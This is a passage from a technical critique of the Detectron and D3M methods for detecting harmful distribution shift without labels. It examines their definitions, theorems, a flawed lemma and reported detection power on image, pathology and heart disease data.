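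D3M also restricts the choice of *f*. The Detectron can test an existing neural network without changing its predictions, since the classifiers it trains to disagree are separate copies. To use D3M, the developer has to build *f* with a Bayesian last layer or replace the last layer of an existing network. Replacing it can take little training. For Camelyon17, Nguyen and colleagues froze the features of a trained ResNet-34 and trained only the new layer for two epochs. But the new model's predictions may differ from the original's, so the developer has to check its accuracy again.

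The same approach can work for text if a language model such as BERT extracts the features and a Bayesian layer classifies them. According to Nguyen and colleagues, D3M does not yet work for classifiers that consist of a prompt to a language model, because D3M has to sample from a trained Bayesian last layer.

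## When disagreement means lost accuracy, and when it does not

An alarm from the Detectron or D3M is evidence that rival classifiers can disagree with *f* more on the new inputs than on the old ones. The test can't directly measure whether *f* has also become less accurate, because it never uses the correct labels of the new inputs. It raises an alarm based on the rivals it can find. An example with a single variable shows how an alarm and a loss of accuracy can occur separately.

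Each slide has one score. Old scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and new scores evenly between 1 and 2. The deployed model *f* predicts tumour when the score is at least 0.5, and this rule classifies every old slide correctly. It therefore predicts tumour for every new slide.

Suppose the function class consists of intervals, rules of the form "tumour if the score is between *a* and *b*". The interval from 0.5 to 1 agrees with *f* on all the old slides and disagrees with it on all the new ones, so the test raises an alarm. *f* is still perfect if every slide from 0.5 upward is a tumour, but it is wrong on every new slide if scores above 1 come from healthy tissue with an unusual stain. The training data and the new inputs are the same in both cases, so the test must give the same result.

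If the class contains only thresholds, rules of the form "tumour if the score is at least θ", then a threshold that is accurate on the old slides must lie close to 0.5. It therefore predicts tumour for every new slide, as *f* does. A threshold of 2 would disagree with *f* on the new slides, but it misclassifies half of the old ones. The method therefore raises no alarm, even if *f* is wrong on all of the new slides.

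| Function class | Tumours really are | Error of *f* on new slides | Highest disagreement on new slides by an accurate rival | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.5 and above | 0% | 100% | Yes |
| Intervals | 0.5 to 1 | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Thresholds | 0.5 and above | 0% | 0% | No |
| Thresholds | 0.5 to 1 | 100% | 0% | No |

In this example, the alarm depends only on the function class, and the error of *f* depends only on the correct rule.

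### Harm as disagreement among good models

The formal definition by Ginsberg and colleagues has three ingredients: a loss ℓ, a limit *L* on that loss, and a function class *F*. A covariate shift is harmful if *F* contains a group of two or more models $h_1, h_2, \dots$ such that every model satisfies $\ell(h_i, P) \le L$ and

$$\Pr_{x \sim Q}\left[\text{some } h_i(x) \ne h_j(x)\right] > \Pr_{x \sim P}\left[\text{some } h_i(x) \ne h_j(x)\right].$$

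The appendix states the loss condition correctly in words, but the formula below it has the inequality reversed, so it selects models whose loss is above the limit. This can change whether a shift counts as harmful. Thresholds of 1 and 2 both classify every old slide as healthy, so each is wrong on half of them, but they disagree on all the new slides. With a limit of 5% error, these two models would make the shift harmful for the threshold class under the printed formula. The shift is not harmful under the definition in words, because all thresholds with at most 5% error lie between 0.45 and 0.55 and agree on every new slide.

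The definition does not include *f*. If one hospital deploys the rule "0.5 and above" and another deploys "0.5 to 1", one hospital's model is right about every new slide and the other's is wrong about all of them. Both models come from the interval class, so the definition counts the shift as harmful for both hospitals. Because it uses no labels, it cannot distinguish the two cases.

The same caution applies to the paper's Bayesian calculation, which starts from a uniform prior on the two disagreement rates and derives the probability that *g* truly disagrees with *f* more often on *Q* than on *P*. If *g* disagrees on six of ten unseen new slides and on one of ten unseen old ones, that probability is 98.8%. Ginsberg and colleagues describe it as a measure of how likely a harmful shift is, but in the interval example it approaches 100% as slides accumulate, even if *f* never makes a mistake.

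### How much disagreement a function class allows

Nguyen and colleagues define the two ideas separately. Post-deployment deterioration means that *f* has a higher error on *Q* than on *P*, which is harm in the ordinary sense. Disagreement-based deterioration means that some other classifier in *F* is accurate on *P* and differs from *f* more often on *Q* than on *P*. When they call a shift "deteriorating" in their theorems, they mean the second.

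A rival classifier counts as accurate if its error is within a set limit. The definition allows any limit below 100%, so a threshold of 2, which has 50% error, could qualify as a rival and make the shift deteriorating even when only threshold classifiers are considered. The theorems are stricter and set the limit at $\epsilon_f$, the error of *f* on *P*.

This definition can also classify a shift differently from Ginsberg and colleagues' group definition. In the earlier example of ten rivals that each disagree with *f* on a separate tenth of the new slides, no single rival disagrees with *f* more often on *Q* than on *P*, so the shift is non-deteriorating. But any two rivals agree on all the old slides and differ on a fifth of the new ones, so the shift is harmful under the group definition.

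Let $F_P$ be the set of models in *F* whose error on *P* is at most $\epsilon_f$, and let $\mathrm{dis}_P(g)$ and $\mathrm{dis}_Q(g)$ be the probabilities that *g* differs from *f* on an old and on a new input. Nguyen and colleagues measure disagreement-based deterioration by the largest gap,

$$\xi = \max_{g \in F_P}\left[\mathrm{dis}_Q(g) - \mathrm{dis}_P(g)\right].$$

It is never negative, because *f* itself belongs to $F_P$ and has a gap of zero. For problems with two classes, they prove that

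$$\xi = \|P-Q\|_{TV} - 2\eta,$$

where the first term is the total variation distance and η measures how poorly the accurate rivals can exploit the shift.

To define η, they construct an artificial distribution *U*. Half of its inputs are old ones with the label that *f* gives them, and half are new ones with the opposite label. A rival's error on *U* is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{dis}_P(g) + \tfrac12\left(1 - \mathrm{dis}_Q(g)\right),$$

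so the lowest error in $F_P$ is $(1-\xi)/2$. A classifier with no restrictions would agree with *f* wherever old inputs are more common and contradict it wherever new ones are. Its error is $(1 - \|P-Q\|_{TV})/2$. The difference between these two errors is η, and rearranging gives the formula.

In the example, the old and new scores do not overlap, so the total variation distance is 1. The interval from 0.5 to 1 makes no mistakes on *U*, so η = 0 and ξ = 1. The only threshold as accurate as *f* on the old slides is 0.5. It classifies the old half of *U* correctly and the new half incorrectly, so η = ½ and ξ = 0.

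Each rival defines a region, the set of inputs on which it contradicts *f*. Total variation distance is the largest amount by which *Q*'s probability can exceed *P*'s on any region, while ξ is restricted to the regions that accurate rivals can define. A disagreement test is therefore a two-sample test that can detect only differences between *P* and *Q* on those regions.

A domain classifier with the same function class can detect a shift even when ξ is 0. Ginsberg and colleagues compare their definition with the A-distance, which measures how well the best binary classifier in a class can tell old inputs from new ones, on a scale from 0 to 2. A threshold of 1 separates the old scores from the new ones perfectly, so the A-distance for thresholds is 2 although ξ is 0.

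### When every shift counts as harmful

A richer function class allows disagreement in more regions. Suppose *F* contains every possible rule, and both *f* and its rivals must be perfect on the old slides. A rival must then agree with *f* wherever old slides occur but can assign any label elsewhere, so ξ equals the share of new inputs that fall where old ones never do. A scanner that gives every slide a contrast outside the old range could put all the new slides there. The gap would then equal the total variation distance, and the test would flag the new slides whether or not *f* classifies them accurately.

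Allowing any extra errors on *P* makes the problem worse. Suppose the new scores are instead spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, so they are the upper half of the old ones and *f* is right about all of them. A threshold of 0.55 misclassifies 5% of the old slides and 10% of the new ones. With an error limit of 5%, this shift is therefore harmful by Ginsberg and colleagues' definition, even when only threshold classifiers are allowed.

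If the class of classifiers is rich enough and the inputs are continuous, the same construction works for any difference between *P* and *Q*. Some region must have new inputs that are more common than old ones, and a rival classifier can disagree with *f* in part of that region while staying within its allowance. Every shift is then harmful by definition. With enough data and a perfect search, the test becomes an ordinary test for any shift.

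Nguyen and colleagues note that flexible models can capture complex patterns, but that for very flexible classes η can be so low that most shifts are deteriorating. Ginsberg and colleagues accept a similar consequence. They argue that more shifts *should* count as harmful when *F* is more expressive, because the training data then determine fewer of the answers. This is reasonable as a claim about what is known about *f*, but a more expressive *F* does not make *f* less accurate.

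For neural networks, the full function class poorly describes the rivals that the Detectron's training reaches. The class includes many contrary rivals, since some setting of the weights can classify the training digits correctly and misclassify digits rotated by 30 degrees. Ginsberg and colleagues intend the Detectron's short training run to reach only rivals that stay accurate on everything *f* has learned to handle, including inputs outside the training data. If this works, harmless shifts produce little extra disagreement. But the reachable rivals depend on the learning rate, the number of epochs and the data, and no theorem guarantees that they disagree with *f* only where *f* is likely to be wrong.

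Model classes that are too simple cause missed alarms. Ginsberg and colleagues consider this limitation unavoidable but expect it to matter less in practice, because a model too simple for the true rule will often do badly on held-out data from *P* and so is unlikely to be deployed. The last row of the table is a counterexample. If the tumours are the slides between 0.5 and 1, no threshold matches the true rule, but a threshold of 0.5 classifies every old slide correctly, so good accuracy on *P* does not show that the class is rich enough for *Q*.

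### What D3M's theorems guarantee

The theorems of Nguyen and colleagues apply to the idealised version of D3M, which compares two maxima:

$$D_P = \max_{g \in F_P}\mathrm{dis}_P(g), \qquad D_Q = \max_{g \in F_P}\mathrm{dis}_Q(g).$$

With enough data, it raises an alarm if $D_Q$ is greater than $D_P$. This is sufficient for ξ to be positive but not necessary, because different rivals may attain the two maxima. The exact relation is

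$$\xi \;\ge\; D_Q - D_P \;\ge\; \xi - 2\epsilon_f.$$

The lower limit holds because two models that are each wrong on at most a fraction $\epsilon_f$ of the old inputs can disagree on at most $2\epsilon_f$ of them.

**False alarms.** If no accurate rival disagrees with *f* more often on *Q* than on *P*, then $D_Q$ cannot exceed $D_P$. The general bound for this case is close to the significance level α when there are enough training data. If $D_Q$ is strictly lower, the false-alarm rate can fall to a smaller value γ, plus the same training-data term, once the batch size *m* is of the order of

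$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{d_P + \ln(1/\gamma)} - \sqrt{d_P + \ln(1/\alpha)}}{D_P - D_Q}\right)^2.$$

Here $d_P$ is the VC dimension of $F_P$. As described earlier, the proof has a gap because it uses an upper bound on the calibration threshold as a lower bound. The conclusion is still correct for large batches, because as a batch grows, its highest disagreement rate approaches $D_Q$, while the calibration rates approach the higher value $D_P$.

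**Power.** If $D_Q$ is greater than $D_P$, the probability of a missed alarm falls to β, apart from the training-data term, once *m* is of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{d_P + \ln(1/\beta)} + \sqrt{d_P + \ln(1/\alpha)}}{\xi - 2\epsilon_f}\right)^2.$$

Because the constant is unknown, the bound shows how the number of slides a hospital needs scales, but not the number itself. If ξ is 30 percentage points, the denominator is 20 points when *f* errs on 5% of old slides and 10 points when it errs on 10%, so the bound requires about four times as many slides in the second case. At an error rate of 15% or more, the bound gives no useful guarantee.

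A good *f* also leaves fewer rivals. The class of all intervals has VC dimension 2. If *f* is perfect on the old slides, its accurate rivals all start at 0.5 and end at 1 or later, so their VC dimension is only 1. Nguyen and colleagues note that $d_P$ can be far smaller than the dimension of the whole class, which suggests that small batches may be enough for monitoring.

Both theorems are about disagreement, so they can hold even when the test is wrong about accuracy. With thresholds, when *f* is wrong on every new slide, the shift still counts as "non-deteriorating", so the false-alarm theorem covers it. With intervals, the power theorem predicts an alarm even when *f* is right on every new slide.

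### Shifts that more data cannot reveal

In a third, intermediate case, ξ is positive but $D_Q$ is no greater than $D_P$. Nguyen and colleagues state that the test's power then stays on the order of the significance level, no matter how many inputs arrive.

A small change to the interval example produces this case. The correct rule is now "tumour between 0.4 and 1", and *f* still has its threshold at 0.5, so it misclassifies 10% of the old slides. Of the new slides, 85% score between 0.6 and 0.9 and the other 15% between 1 and 2, so *f*'s error rate rises from 10% to 15%.

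The interval from 0.5 to 1 has the same 10% error on the old slides as *f*. It disagrees with *f* on none of the old slides and 15% of the new ones, so ξ is 15 points. Another accurate rival, the interval from 0.3 to 2, disagrees with *f* on 20% of the old slides. No accurate rival can disagree with *f* between 0.6 and 0.9, so $D_Q$ is 15% and $D_P$ is 20%.

In a batch of 1,000 new slides, the highest disagreement count is therefore about 150, while the calibration threshold at the 5% level is at least about 220, so the test almost never raises an alarm. Alarms are even less likely with larger batches.

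The proof of this negative result again treats an upper bound as a lower bound, so it does not establish what happens in small batches or when the two maxima are equal. Failure in large batches is still certain in the example, where $D_Q$ is clearly lower.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend training *f* to be more accurate on *P*. If *f* had its threshold at 0.4, it would classify every old slide correctly, and so would all its accurate rivals. $D_P$ would therefore be zero, and one disagreement on a new slide would trigger an alarm. In 96% of cases, a batch of 20 contains at least one slide above 1. This remedy may not be available for a real model with an irreducible error rate.

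In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, Nguyen and colleagues report that the practical version of D3M samples more predictions from outside $F_P$ than the theory permits but still performs well on their data sets. In the example, rivals outside $F_P$ would include the threshold of 2, which can disagree on every new slide only because it is wrong about half of the old ones.

### Lemma A.1 and the missing link to accuracy

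A guarantee about disagreement is also a guarantee about accuracy only if the two kinds of deterioration coincide. Nguyen and colleagues want a label-free quantity that changes if and only if *f* deteriorates, and they write that disagreement has this property under certain assumptions about the shift. They give those assumptions in Lemma A.1 of the version of their paper that does not yet name its hospital data set.

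The lemma assumes that the correct rule is the same under *P* and *Q*, and that their total variation distance is at most κ. It states that the two kinds of deterioration are equivalent if

$$\mathrm{dis}_Q(g) - \mathrm{dis}_P(g) \ge 2(\kappa + \epsilon),$$

where ε is the error allowed on *P*.

One direction needs no such condition. If *f* has become less accurate and *F* contains the correct rule, that rule can serve as the rival. It disagrees with *f* exactly where *f* is wrong, and so more often on *Q* than on *P*. If *F* does not contain the correct rule, *f* can be always wrong with no accurate rival to disagree with it, as in the last row of the table.

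The other direction, from disagreement to lost accuracy, is the one that would justify interpreting an alarm as harm. Here the condition is impossible to meet. Its left side is the difference between the probabilities that *Q* and *P* assign to one region, the inputs on which *g* differs from *f*. That difference cannot exceed the total variation distance, which is at most κ. The lemma's own proof uses this inequality. The condition therefore requires

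$$2(\kappa + \epsilon) \le \kappa,$$

which is true only if κ and ε are both zero. Then *P* equals *Q*, and there is no shift to detect.

In the interval example, κ is 1, so the lemma requires a gap of at least 2, but the largest possible gap is 1. For a milder shift with κ = 0.3 and an error of 5%, it requires a gap of at least 70 percentage points, but the gap can be at most 30.

A tighter calculation along the same lines does not repair the lemma. If *g* differs from *f* on a share $\mathrm{dis}_Q(g)$ of the new inputs, the error of *f* there is at least $\mathrm{dis}_Q(g)$ minus the error of *g*, which is at most ε + κ. Concluding that the error of *f* exceeds ε therefore requires $\mathrm{dis}_Q(g)$ to be greater than 2ε + κ. But two models that each have error at most ε on the old inputs differ on at most 2ε of those inputs, and hence on at most 2ε + κ of the new ones, so this condition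 cannot hold.

The first row of the table rules out any other repair based on the same assumptions. There, the correct rule does not change, *F* contains it, *f* is perfect on the old slides, and the gap is as large as it can be, but *f* loses no accuracy. The theorems on false alarms and power do not depend on the lemma. But the step from "some rival disagrees" to "*f* is less accurate" fails, so the claim that D3M provably detects model failure holds only if "failure" means disagreement.

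Assuming that *g* is at least as accurate as *f* on *Q* could supply that step. On every input where *f* and *g* differ, at least one of them is wrong, so their error rates on *Q* sum to at least $\mathrm{dis}_Q(g)$. If they differ on 60% of the new slides, then under this assumption *f* errs on at least 30%. But the test selects *g* for its disagreement, and nothing in the procedure makes it as plausible as *f* on new inputs. For example, few experts would take seriously a rival interval that ends exactly where the old data end, unless they had a further reason to.

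The theory is more informative when disagreement is low. If *F* contains the correct rule, the error of *f* can rise by at most ξ, because ξ is the maximum over a set of rivals that includes the correct rule. If *f* errs on 7% of old slides and ξ is 5 points, it errs on at most 12% of new ones. Rosenfeld and Garg also use low disagreement to bound error. However, ξ can still be large without an alarm if the batch is too small, training missed the best rival, or $D_P$ hides the gap, as in the example with 1,000 slides.

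### Changes in the correct labels

All of these results assume that the relation between inputs and correct labels stays fixed. Suppose instead that the new scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, like the old ones, but pathologists now count only slides scoring 0.7 or higher as tumours. The error of *f* rises from zero to 20%. If the labels were reversed, it would rise to 100%.

No test that uses only the new inputs, the old data and *f* can detect either change. Batches of new slides have the same distribution as before, so every test result is as likely as before, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has only 5% power. A larger batch, a richer function class or a better disagreement loss makes no difference. Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge this at the start of their paper, writing that covariate shift is the only kind of shift anyone can identify without labels.

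Nguyen and colleagues define post-deployment deterioration more broadly, allowing the correct rule to differ between training and deployment. But in Lemma A.1 they assume the rule is the same in both. D3M therefore cannot detect all the deterioration that their definition includes.

If the inputs and the correct rule change together, a test may raise an alarm because of the inputs, but the amount of disagreement does not measure the change in the rule. This could matter for the heart disease data, where a changed rule may explain part of the neural network's failure in the second group of hospitals. If so, an alarm comes from differences between the patients that happen to accompany the changed rule. A hospital with the same changed rule but patients like those in the training data would have no more alarms than usual.

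Detecting such a change requires labels. Nguyen and colleagues cite methods that use them. One, by Podkopaev and Ramdas, tracks a model's errors as the correct labels arrive, immediately or after a delay. Another, MLDemon, lets the operator ask experts for labels from time to time.

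## Power on small samples compared with ordinary two-sample tests

The theorems don't specify their constants, so only experiments can show how many inputs a test needs. Ginsberg and colleagues ran the main experiments in 2022, on CIFAR-10.1, Camelyon17 and the heart disease data. For each data set, they trained a model to be monitored, set alarm thresholds for batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs at the 5% significance level, and tested 100 random batches of each size from the shifted data. They measured power as the share of these batches that triggered an alarm.

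The comparison includes seven other tests run on the same data. Four are the ordinary tests described earlier: black box shift detection, the classifier two-sample test, deep-kernel MMD and H-divergence. Two more use a deep ensemble of five networks for the images and ten for the heart patients. One counts the inputs on which the networks do not all agree, and the other compares the entropies of their average predictions. The seventh, relative Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input's internal features lie from those typical of each class, compared with their distance from the training data as a whole.

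The table gives the power in percent for 10 / 20 / 50 inputs.

| Test | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, disagreement | 37 / 54 / 83 | 97 / 100 / 96 | 24 / 57 / 82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 35 / 56 / 92 | 97 / 100 / 100 | 45 / 88 / 100 |
| Deep ensemble, disagreement | 23 / 40 / 74 | 10 / 11 / 13 | 2 / 0 / 32 |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 33 / 52 / 68 | 14 / 26 / 82 | 13 / 32 / 64 |
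| Classifier two-sample test | 3 / 4 / 4 | 11 / 59 / 59 | 15 / 51 / 98 |
| Deep-kernel MMD | 24 / 10 / 5 | 42 / 62 / 69 | 9 / 12 / 27 |
| Black box shift detection | 7 / 5 / 12 | 16 / 38 / 87 | 13 / 22 / 46 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 5 / 3 / 4 | 16 / 40 / 89 | 11 / 36 / 66 |
| H-divergence | 2 / 5 / 4 | 3 / 7 / 23 | 15 / 26 / 37 |

A test that cannot detect the shift still raises an alarm for about 5% of batches, so a detection rate near 5% means the test has failed. On CIFAR-10.1 with 10 or 20 images, four of the seven baselines do no better than that.

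The Detectron's lead is largest on Camelyon17 with ten slides, where its power is 97%, compared with 42% for the best baseline, deep-kernel MMD. The best baseline is usually the ensemble on CIFAR-10.1, deep-kernel MMD on the smaller Camelyon17 batches, and the classifier two-sample test on heart disease. An operator would not know in advance which baseline to choose, so the Detectron's steady results across all three data sets are also an advantage.

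Ginsberg and colleagues write that the Detectron methods outperform all baselines on all three tasks. The entropy variant does so in every column of the results table, though sometimes by very little. But the disagreement variant has less power than the classifier two-sample test on heart disease with 50 patients, at 82% compared with 98%.

Even the Detectron misses many shifts in the smallest batches. With ten images from CIFAR-10.1, it raises no alarm about two-thirds of the time. Testing several small batches instead of one large batch is a poor solution because it raises the false-alarm rate. If the disagreement variant tests five independent batches of ten images, it raises at least one alarm about 90% of the time when the data has shifted, but also 23% of the time when it hasn't. A single batch of 50 gives 83% power with a 5% false-alarm rate.

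### How precise the figures are

Each power figure comes from 100 batches, so a figure near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, and the difference between two such figures has a standard error of seven. On CIFAR-10.1, the Detectron's better variant leads the ensemble by only four points with 10 or 20 images, which could easily be chance. With 50 images, the entropy variant leads by 18 points, which is too large to be easily explained by chance.

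The published standard errors leave out the uncertainty in the alarm threshold. For each batch size, all 100 shifted batches share a threshold set from the same 100 calibration runs, and the true false-alarm rate of such a threshold is commonly between 3.6% and 8.2%. If the test statistic is normally distributed and the shift changes its mean but not its spread, a test with 54% power at a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% has 48% power at 3.6% and 64% at 8.2%. Uncertainty in the threshold can therefore affect the power estimate more than the random choice of test batches does.

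The heart disease figures are the least certain. The 100 shifted batches of 50 patients came from only 323 people, so each person appeared in about 15 batches. The calibration runs also reused a pool of about 120 patients from the original distribution, which can push the false-alarm rate above 5%.

Some baseline figures also look odd. A test should gain power with more data, but the power of deep-kernel MMD on CIFAR-10.1 falls from 24% with 10 images to 5% with 50. Either training the kernel on so few images gave erratic results, or the true false-alarm rate with 10 images was well above 5%. If the false-alarm rate was also too high on Camelyon17, the Detectron's true lead there is larger than the table shows. The power of the classifier two-sample test also fails to rise on Camelyon17, staying at 59% when the batch grows from 20 slides to 50.

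### When the other tests catch up

For heart disease, Ginsberg and colleagues also tested batches of up to 100 patients. The classifier two-sample test matched the Detectron's power at 40 patients. The deep ensemble, black box shift detection and relative Mahalanobis distance matched it at 100. An operator who can wait for 100 patients may therefore get the same power from a test that needs no retraining.

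The sample size an ordinary two-sample test needs depends on the shift. With 50 inputs, black box shift detection has 87% power on Camelyon17 but only 12% on CIFAR-10.1. Deep-kernel MMD needed about 2,000 images from each set to detect the CIFAR-10.1 shift in three runs out of four. Earlier evaluations of deep-kernel MMD and H-divergence had used at least 200 inputs, so the 2022 comparison tested both methods on much smaller samples than those on which they had done well. Ginsberg and colleagues discussed H-divergence with its developers and tried training its autoencoders on old data first, but its power on small batches stayed low.

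Ginsberg and colleagues separately compared the Detectron with Projection Norm, which Yu and colleagues published in 2022 to predict a model's error on unlabelled data. Projection Norm trains a network on the new inputs, using *f*'s predictions as labels, and measures how far its weights end up from those of a reference network. Ginsberg and colleagues turned this measure into a test by calibrating it on unseen inputs from *P*. On CIFAR-10.1, the test's power was 11% with 10 images, 17% with 20 and 39% with 50, compared with 35%, 56% and 92% for the Detectron's entropy variant.

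With larger batches, Projection Norm rose to 48% at 100 images, 76% at 200 and 99% at 500. It therefore needs between 200 and 500 images to match the Detectron's result with 50. According to Ginsberg and colleagues, it also takes at least as much computation.

### What training on the new inputs adds

The deep ensemble is an ablation, which leaves out training on the new inputs to measure how much that step contributes. Its networks have the same design as *f* and learn from the same labelled data, so they disagree only because of their different random starting points.

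The ensemble achieves most of the Detectron's power on CIFAR-10.1, but not on Camelyon17. With ten slides, it detects the shift in 10% of batches by disagreement and 14% by entropy, compared with 97% for both Detectron variants. With 50 slides, ensemble disagreement still reaches only 13%. Since *f* loses 12 points of accuracy at the new hospital, the ensemble probably misses the shift because networks trained on the same three hospitals learn similar features and make the same mistakes elsewhere. Training a classifier to disagree with *f* can produce an alternative that random starting points do not.

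The two Detectron variants differ little on images, but on heart disease data the entropy variant has much higher power, 88% against 57% with 20 patients. Entropy also changes when a classifier moves only partway towards another answer, and ties between disagreement counts may reduce the disagreement variant's power. Part of the entropy variant's advantage may instead come from unusually low entropies, which its two-sided test can detect.

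Ginsberg and colleagues recommend entropy for its power but consider disagreement easier to interpret. They base this on ensembles of ten disagreeing classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. As each new classifier removed more images, accuracy on the remaining images rose in both sets, which suggests that the classifiers tended to disagree first on images that *f* had misclassified. Ginsberg's thesis adds that accuracy rose almost linearly with the share of images removed, and that far more of the shifted images than of the unshifted ones had to be removed to reach perfect accuracy.

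### The cost of splitting ten inputs

The classifier two-sample test loses much of its power in small batches because it holds out half of the new inputs for measurement. In the earlier example with ten new and ten old inputs, it had to classify nine of the ten held-out inputs correctly. With 20 of each, it must classify 15 out of 20 correctly, or 75%. With 50 of each, the threshold falls to 33 out of 50, or 66%, and the classifier has five times as many training examples as it had with ten. This helps explain why the test's power on heart disease rises from 15% to 51% and then to 98%.

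The Detectron trains on all the new inputs and corrects for this with its calibration runs. Ginsberg and colleagues conclude that disagreeing classifiers detect shifts better than domain classifiers do, but their comparison changes both what the classifier learns and how much of the batch it learns from.

A domain classifier could also avoid the split. The test would train the classifier on the whole batch, measure its accuracy on that batch, and compare the result with 100 calibration runs in which the "new" inputs came from *P*. The 2022 experiments did not include such a test. H-divergence reuses all its data, but its autoencoders learn to reconstruct inputs rather than to separate old from new. The table therefore does not show how much of the Detectron's advantage comes from disagreement and how much from avoiding the split. The ensemble's results do not separate the two effects either,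 because the ensemble does not train on the new inputs.

### Trees against neural networks

On heart disease, the Detectron and the classifier two-sample test used boosted trees, while the other baselines used a small neural network. Ginsberg and colleagues justify this by saying the two models performed similarly on the old patients. The trees ranked a random sick patient above a random healthy one 88% of the time, and the network did so 85% of the time. On the new patients, these figures fell to 70% and 42%. The shift affected the two models very differently, so tests that rely on one model's features or probabilities may have quite different power if they use the other model's instead.

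With 20 patients, the Detectron has 88% power and the ensemble has 32%, but this gap reflects a difference in model as well as in test. The classifier two-sample test is a fairer comparison because it also uses trees. The Detectron's entropy variant beats this test by 30 percentage points with 10 patients, 37 with 20 and 2 with 50. The disagreement variant leads by 9 points with 10 patients and 6 with 20, differences that could be due to chance.

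The Detectron's use of trees is still a practical strength. Trees often do better than neural networks on tables of patient data, and relative Mahalanobis distance and deep-kernel MMD were designed for neural networks. A hospital that already uses trees can test them directly with the Detectron, without training a network just for monitoring.

### Power to detect change and power to detect errors

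The shift was harmful in all three experiments, so the results cannot show that the Detectron distinguishes harmful shifts from harmless ones. A test that raised an alarm for any change in the inputs, harmful or not, would score 100% in every column of the table.

On Camelyon17, the error rate of the model *f* rises from 7% to 19% at the new hospital, which adds about one error to a batch of ten slides. Suppose a pathologist labels all ten, and the hospital tests whether *f* makes more errors than before. At the 5% level, the test raises an alarm only if there are at least three errors, which happens in 29% of batches from the new hospital. With 50 labelled slides, the threshold is eight errors and the power is 76%. The Detectron's disagreement variant has a power of 97% with ten slides and 96% with 50, without any labels, so it responds to more than the rise in errors.

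The Detectron also outperforms error counting on CIFAR-10.1, where the error rate rises from 13% to 23%. Counting errors on labelled images gives a power of 18% with ten images and 49% with 50, below both variants of the Detectron. No test that depended only on the number of errors could do so well, so the Detectron must be using the change in the images themselves, which can affect a whole batch, including images that *f* classifies correctly. This makes it a useful early warning, but its power to detect shift doesn't show that it can measure lost accuracy.

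The Detectron's power does not track how much accuracy the model loses. Accuracy falls by 12 points on Camelyon17 and 10 on CIFAR-10.1, yet with ten inputs the Detectron detects the Camelyon17 shift almost every time and the CIFAR-10.1 shift about a third of the time. The obvious difference is that the new hospital's slides in Camelyon17 have visibly higher contrast, while CIFAR-10.1 images look much like those in CIFAR-10.

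The extreme case is a change in the correct labels with no change in the inputs. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested this with a label-free detector for tabular foundation models, which are large pre-trained models for data in tables. It measured the probability that the detector rates a random shifted batch as more suspicious than a random unshifted one. On nine of ten data sets, this probability stayed within three percentage points of its no-shift level, although the models' accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points.

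### D3M's results

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on the same three data sets and batch sizes. They trained and calibrated ten monitors for each batch size and tested each on 100 shifted batches. The table shows the average power in percent and the standard deviation across the ten monitors, alongside the Detectron's results from 2022.

| Data set and batch size | D3M at the 10% level | Detectron, disagreement, at the 5% level | Detectron, entropy, at the 5% level |
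|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, 10 | 38 ± 19 | 24 | 45 |
| Heart disease, 20 | 25 ± 28 | 57 | 88 |
| Heart disease, 50 | 69 ± 33 | 82 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10.1, 10 | 40 ± 10 | 37 | 35 |
| CIFAR-10.1, 20 | 45 ± 10 | 54 | 56 |
| CIFAR-10.1, 50 | 74 ± 12 | 83 | 92 |
| Camelyon17, 10 | 89 ± 20 | 97 | 97 |
| Camelyon17, 20 | 93 ± 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Camelyon17, 50 | 99 ± 2 | 96 | 100 |

The comparison in the 2025 paper is seriously flawed because D3M was allowed twice the false-alarm rate of the seven competing methods. Nguyen and colleagues state that they fixed the significance level at 10% for all experiments, but their figures for the competing methods are the 2022 results at the 5% level. All 63 power figures and their margins of error match to the digit, which would not happen in independent runs, least of all at a different significance level.

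Raising the significance level from 5% to 10% can increase power substantially. For a normally distributed statistic whose spread does not change, a power of 24% at the 5% level corresponds to 37% at the 10% level. That increase would almost close the gap between the Detectron's disagreement variant and D3M on heart disease with ten patients. On CIFAR-10.1 with ten images, the Detectron's power would rise from 37% to about 51%, compared with D3M's 40%. These conversions are rough, and only a new run at the 10% level could give the real figures.

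Nguyen and colleagues also list only the disagreement variant of the Detectron, under the plain name "Detectron", and not the entropy variant. For the deep ensemble, they list only the entropy version. In their table, D3M has the highest power in three of the nine columns: heart disease with ten patients, CIFAR-10.1 with ten images and Camelyon17 with 50 slides. With the Detectron's entropy variant included, D3M leads only in the CIFAR-10.1 column, by three points at twice the false-alarm allowance. On heart disease with 20 patients, the omission hides a gap of 88% to 25%.

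Two choices described earlier also affect D3M's figures. Nguyen and colleagues picked its settings partly by how much power they gave on shifted data, and counted only monitors whose false-alarm rate on fresh data was below 10%.

The error margins in their table are not comparable either. For the older methods, they are standard errors across 100 batches with one trained model, while for D3M they are standard deviations between separately trained monitors. On heart disease with 20 patients, D3M's average power is 25%, so testing 100 batches would by itself cause a standard deviation of about four points. The actual standard deviation is 28 points, so some monitors detect the shift far more often than others. A hospital that trains one monitor cannot tell from unshifted data which kind it has. This variation may also explain why average power is lower with 20 patients than with ten. Nguyen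 and colleagues acknowledge that D3M is noisier than the other methods, especially on this data set.

D3M does well on larger batches. With 100 inputs, its average power is 93% on heart disease, 91% on CIFAR-10.1 and 100% on Camelyon17, and with 200 it is at least 99% on all three. On CIFAR-10.1, it needs about twice as many images as the Detectron's entropy variant to reach a power of just over 90%, even though it is allowed a higher false-alarm rate. The reasons to use D3M are that it takes less computation after deployment and doesn't need the training data, rather than that it has higher power.

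Nguyen and colleagues also measured power on hospital records, in batches of 200 patients. They trained a model to predict death within 14 days on patients aged 18 to 52, then mixed in growing shares of patients aged over 85. The model became less accurate, and every method they tried detected the change at a significance level of 5%, according to the figure captions. This shift was easy to detect because age is among the roughly 900 recorded features, so a rule that raised an alarm at the first patient over 52 would have detected every mixture without false alarms.

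### Reruns by other groups

The 2025 paper reuses the earlier figures for the Detectron's power, so it does not independently replicate them. Rahul Krishnan of the University of Toronto is also an author of both papers. The 83% for CIFAR-10.1 in Ginsberg's thesis comes from the same experiment as the 2022 table.

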